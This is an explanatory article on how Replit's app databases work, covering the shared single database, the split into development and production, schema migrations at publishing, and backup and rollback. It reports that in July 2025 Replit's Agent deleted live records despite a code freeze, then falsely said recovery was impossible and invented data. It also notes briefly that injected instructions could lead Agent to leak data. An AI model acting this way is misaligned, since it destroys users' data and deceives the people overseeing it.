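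In November 2026, Replit (2026) launched Missions, which coordinates a "swarm" of agents toward a goal within a budget and other limits that the user sets. Replit reports that it used Missions to build DataCat, an internal system for monitoring its software, in two days and within a $3,000 budget. The agents built dashboards, alerts and a tool for tracing requests, then tested the system against performance and reliability targets. The example shows that many agents can contribute to one large project, but not that running a task in several forks gives better results than running it once.

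## How did Replit's databases work before and after the July 2025 deletion?

Most of what an app's users create, such as accounts, orders and messages, goes into a database. Agent can rewrite code it breaks, but it cannot recreate a lost list of orders. Until 2025, Replit gave each app one database, and Agent experimented on it while the app's customers were using it.

### One database for everything

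The company Neon hosted the database, which ran on PostgreSQL, an open-source database system. Agent and the live app shared this database, so when Agent added a column for a new feature, the live app had that column at once. If Agent deleted a table while trying something out, the customers' records in it also disappeared at once. Thom, in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, says that sharing one database made changes simple but risked problems with releases.

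Neon kept a history of all changes to the data, typically for up to seven days. *Replit App History*, a post on Neon's blog (Soto, 2025), explains how Replit used this history. Neon's storage is copy-on-write, like Replit's own disks, so Neon can quickly create a "branch", a second database that starts from the state of the first at a chosen moment.

When a user previewed a checkpoint from, say, three days earlier, Replit asked Neon for a database branch from the exact time of the checkpoint, and Neon started a temporary server for it. Replit then loaded the matching Git commit and Agent's memory from that moment, and ran the old code on the old data. If the user rolled back for good, the branch replaced the current database.

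Because a live app's customers used the same database, rolling it back three days would also have removed three days of their orders.

### The deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an app with Agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. Despite the freeze, Agent deleted live records for 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies on July 18, according to Particle.news' *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database*.

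SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* recounts that Agent then said Replit had no rollback function and claimed to have "destroyed all database versions". Both claims were false, as Lemkin found the next day when rollback worked and restored all the records. The deletion had changed the current database without erasing the history Replit needed to restore it. Even so, Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that Agent had deleted the data "without warning or rollback".

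The deletion reached live records because the app had only one database, and Agent needed write access to it to build the app. Agent was able to make changes during the freeze because the freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr says that enforcing a real one was impossible in Replit's architecture. With separate development and live databases, Agent could still have ignored the freeze and deleted the development data.

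Agent's false statement about recovery was a separate problem. SaaStr notes that Agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. On August 1, Replit announced that Agent could now consult its full public documentation. This access makes a correct answer more likely, but a language model can still get it wrong.

Agent had also invented data, which a second database would not prevent. Particle.news describes the made-up data as an attempt to cover up the deletion, while Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters* lists it alongside Agent's other failures.

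SaaStr also complained that users could not discuss ideas with Agent without risking changes to the code. Replit later introduced Plan Mode, in which Agent can discuss and outline work but does not change the code.

### A separation announced in May

Replit announced the separation of its databases about two months before the deletion, although Digital Watch presents the deletion as the reason for the change. The same post introduced the operating-system restrictions on Agent. It was online by May 21, when Soto linked to it.

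Users did not have the second database yet. Replit's May 16 release notes listed checkpoint previews and a way to explore earlier versions of a project, but no separate databases. The deletion may have sped up the work, but Replit had already decided to replace the single database.

Replit released the beta in July for new apps only. According to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, a summary of the announcement, Replit said it would later move existing apps automatically. It also planned to automate resolving conflicts between the two databases' structures and transferring data between them.

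The rollout confused some users. Replit redesigned its database pane to distinguish development databases from production databases before it had given every app both. In the forum thread *Development Database?*, a user found live data from real users in a database labeled as a development database, and could not find a production database. A reply explained that only the interface had changed so far. The label was misleading for such apps because Agent was still working on live data.

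Since December 4, 2025, Replit has hosted new development databases itself, on a system called Helium. The next day, Replit announced that the new database was the default for all new apps. Older development databases move from Neon to Helium when someone opens the app in the editor. The move can take from a few minutes to a few hours. The storage limit rises from 10 GB to 20 GB, or to 50 GB on the Pro and Enterprise plans. Production databases remain on Neon.

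When somebody forked an app, Replit copied its disk manifest, which gave the fork independent files. But under the Neon system, Replit also copied the database's address, so the fork and the original used the same database. An experiment in the fork could therefore change the original app's live data.

Replit's *Shared database migration* warned that this could affect apps forked before January 9, 2026, and that the shared databases would shut down on June 8. Owners had to give each published app its own production database before then or risk losing data permanently. If the app's own development database did not contain the right data, they first had to export that data from the shared database using shell commands.

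### Two values of DATABASE_URL

An app finds its database through an environment variable called `DATABASE_URL`, which contains an address and a password. According to Replit's *Development and production*, this variable now has two values. It points to the development database in the workspace, including the shell and Agent's sessions, and to the production database in the published app. The same code therefore works in both places without the user or Agent having to choose a database each time.

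The workspace shell may show `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production`, but this variable describes Replit's own platform and does not mean that the shell is connected to live data.

Replit says that Agent cannot modify the production database. For most apps, Agent can still read the data through a read replica, a continuously updated copy whose data it cannot change or delete. It can use the replica to investigate why a customer's order looks wrong, for example, though very recent orders may take a moment to appear. Because Agent can read customers' data, hidden instructions in a web page or email could still lead it to leak that data.

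Users can edit live data by hand, but the production database opens in read-only mode, so they first have to turn on a setting called Enable Editing.

The user can also reveal the production database's connection string, which includes its password. Replit tells users not to paste it into a chat. If Agent had the string, it could probably connect to the database as any other program would and make changes.

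### Changing the live database at publishing

A new feature often needs a new table or column, so changes to the development database's structure eventually have to reach production. Replit applies them when the user publishes. A program called drizzle-kit compares the structures of the two databases and generates the commands that would make production match development. Thom calls this approach deterministic, meaning that the same two structures always lead to the same commands. That would be hard to guarantee if a language model wrote them.

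Publishing normally copies the development database's structure to production but not its data, so test customers stay separate from real ones. Some parts of the structure are not copied, including triggers, which are code the database runs automatically when data changes. An app that relies on a trigger could therefore work in the workspace and fail once published.

Suppose a shop has 600 customers in its production database and 20 invented ones in development. The owner asks Agent to simplify the checkout page. Agent removes the phone number field from the page and then deletes the `phone` column from the development database. This erases the 20 invented numbers but leaves the 600 real ones in place for now. With the old single database, deleting the column would have erased the real numbers immediately.

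When the owner publishes, drizzle-kit finds a `phone` column in production that does not exist in development and plans to delete it. Replit warns that this could remove data and offers a preview, which is a temporary copy of the live app and its database with the change already made. The owner places a test order in the preview, and it works because the new checkout page does not use phone numbers. The owner approves the change, and Replit deletes the column from the live database. The owner later remembers that the delivery driver uses those numbers to call customers.

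Replit's process worked as designed in this example. The owner could use the preview to check that the app ran without the column, but had to know whether anybody still needed the numbers.

Previews are better at finding problems that depend on real data. Suppose Agent adds a rule that no two customers may share an email address. The rule works in development because the 20 invented customers all have different addresses. If two of the 600 real customers share one, the change fails on the copy before it can affect the live app.

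Renaming a column is riskier than it looks. If Agent renames `phone` to `mobile`, a comparison of the two structures shows only that one column is missing and another is new. This could mean either of the following:

```sql
-- A rename, which keeps the numbers
ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN phone TO mobile;

-- A deletion and a new, empty column
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN mobile text;
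```

During publishing, Replit asks the user whether the change is a rename. If the user does not confirm the rename, Replit drops the old column and its data. The live table then has the right column names but no phone numbers.

Some users have found it hard to tell what they were approving. In the forum thread *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, one user intentionally had 84 tables in development and 71 in production. They updated the live database with a separate program and had set `ignoreDatabaseMigrations = true` in `.replit`, but Replit's conflict dialog still appeared. They asked Replit whether pressing Submit would change the live database, and had not received an answer when they wrote the post.

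### Getting data back

Replit restores the two databases in different ways. Development databases are stored on the same kind of copy-on-write disk as the app's files, so a checkpoint can preserve a database by keeping the manifest for its disk. A rollback returns the disk to that version. Replit does not charge separately for this.

Replit has changed the default for rollbacks. In an older version of Replit's *Data recovery*, a rollback restored the code but left the data unchanged unless the user selected "Database". This protected recent test data, but old code could then run on a database with a newer structure. Every checkpoint rollback now restores the development database along with the files and Agent's memory. A rollback still never changes the production database.

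Replit's production databases use point-in-time recovery, which can restore a database to any second in a continuous history. The history covers seven days by default. Users can shorten it to as little as six hours or turn it off, and those on the Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans can extend it to 28 days.

If the shop's owner published at 11:00 and noticed the mistake at 15:00, restoring the database to 10:59 would recover the phone numbers but remove every order placed since then. The restore would also be hard to reverse, because Replit lets users restore to an earlier moment afterward but not to a later one.

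The owner can avoid this by opening a read-only view of the database as it was at 10:59. The view shows the old numbers without changing live data, but someone still has to restore those numbers to the live database.

A restore also leaves the app's code and the development database unchanged. The development database would still have no `phone` column, so the next time the owner published, Replit would propose deleting the column again. To return the code and both databases to the same moment, Replit tells users to restore the production database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish again.

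Paying customers can also schedule daily full backups and keep them for seven days, or for up to 28 days on higher plans. Replit skips these backups while a database is archived, which happens after 24 hours without access. Restoring a backup does not delete the data it replaces, but the user needs Replit's support staff to recover that data.

If somebody removes an entire production database, Replit keeps it for seven days and then deletes it permanently. To recover it within those seven days, the user has to contact support.

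### Databases outside Replit

These protections cover only databases that Replit manages. Some apps use a database from another company, such as Supabase, and keep its address and password as secrets, which Agent can probably read and use.

If the workspace and the published app use the same outside database, Agent can change live data while building, as it could in Lemkin's app. The permissions attached to the database password determine what Agent can do there, and recovery depends on the other company's backups. To separate building from live use, the owner has to create a second database for testing with that company and put only the test database's password in the workspace.
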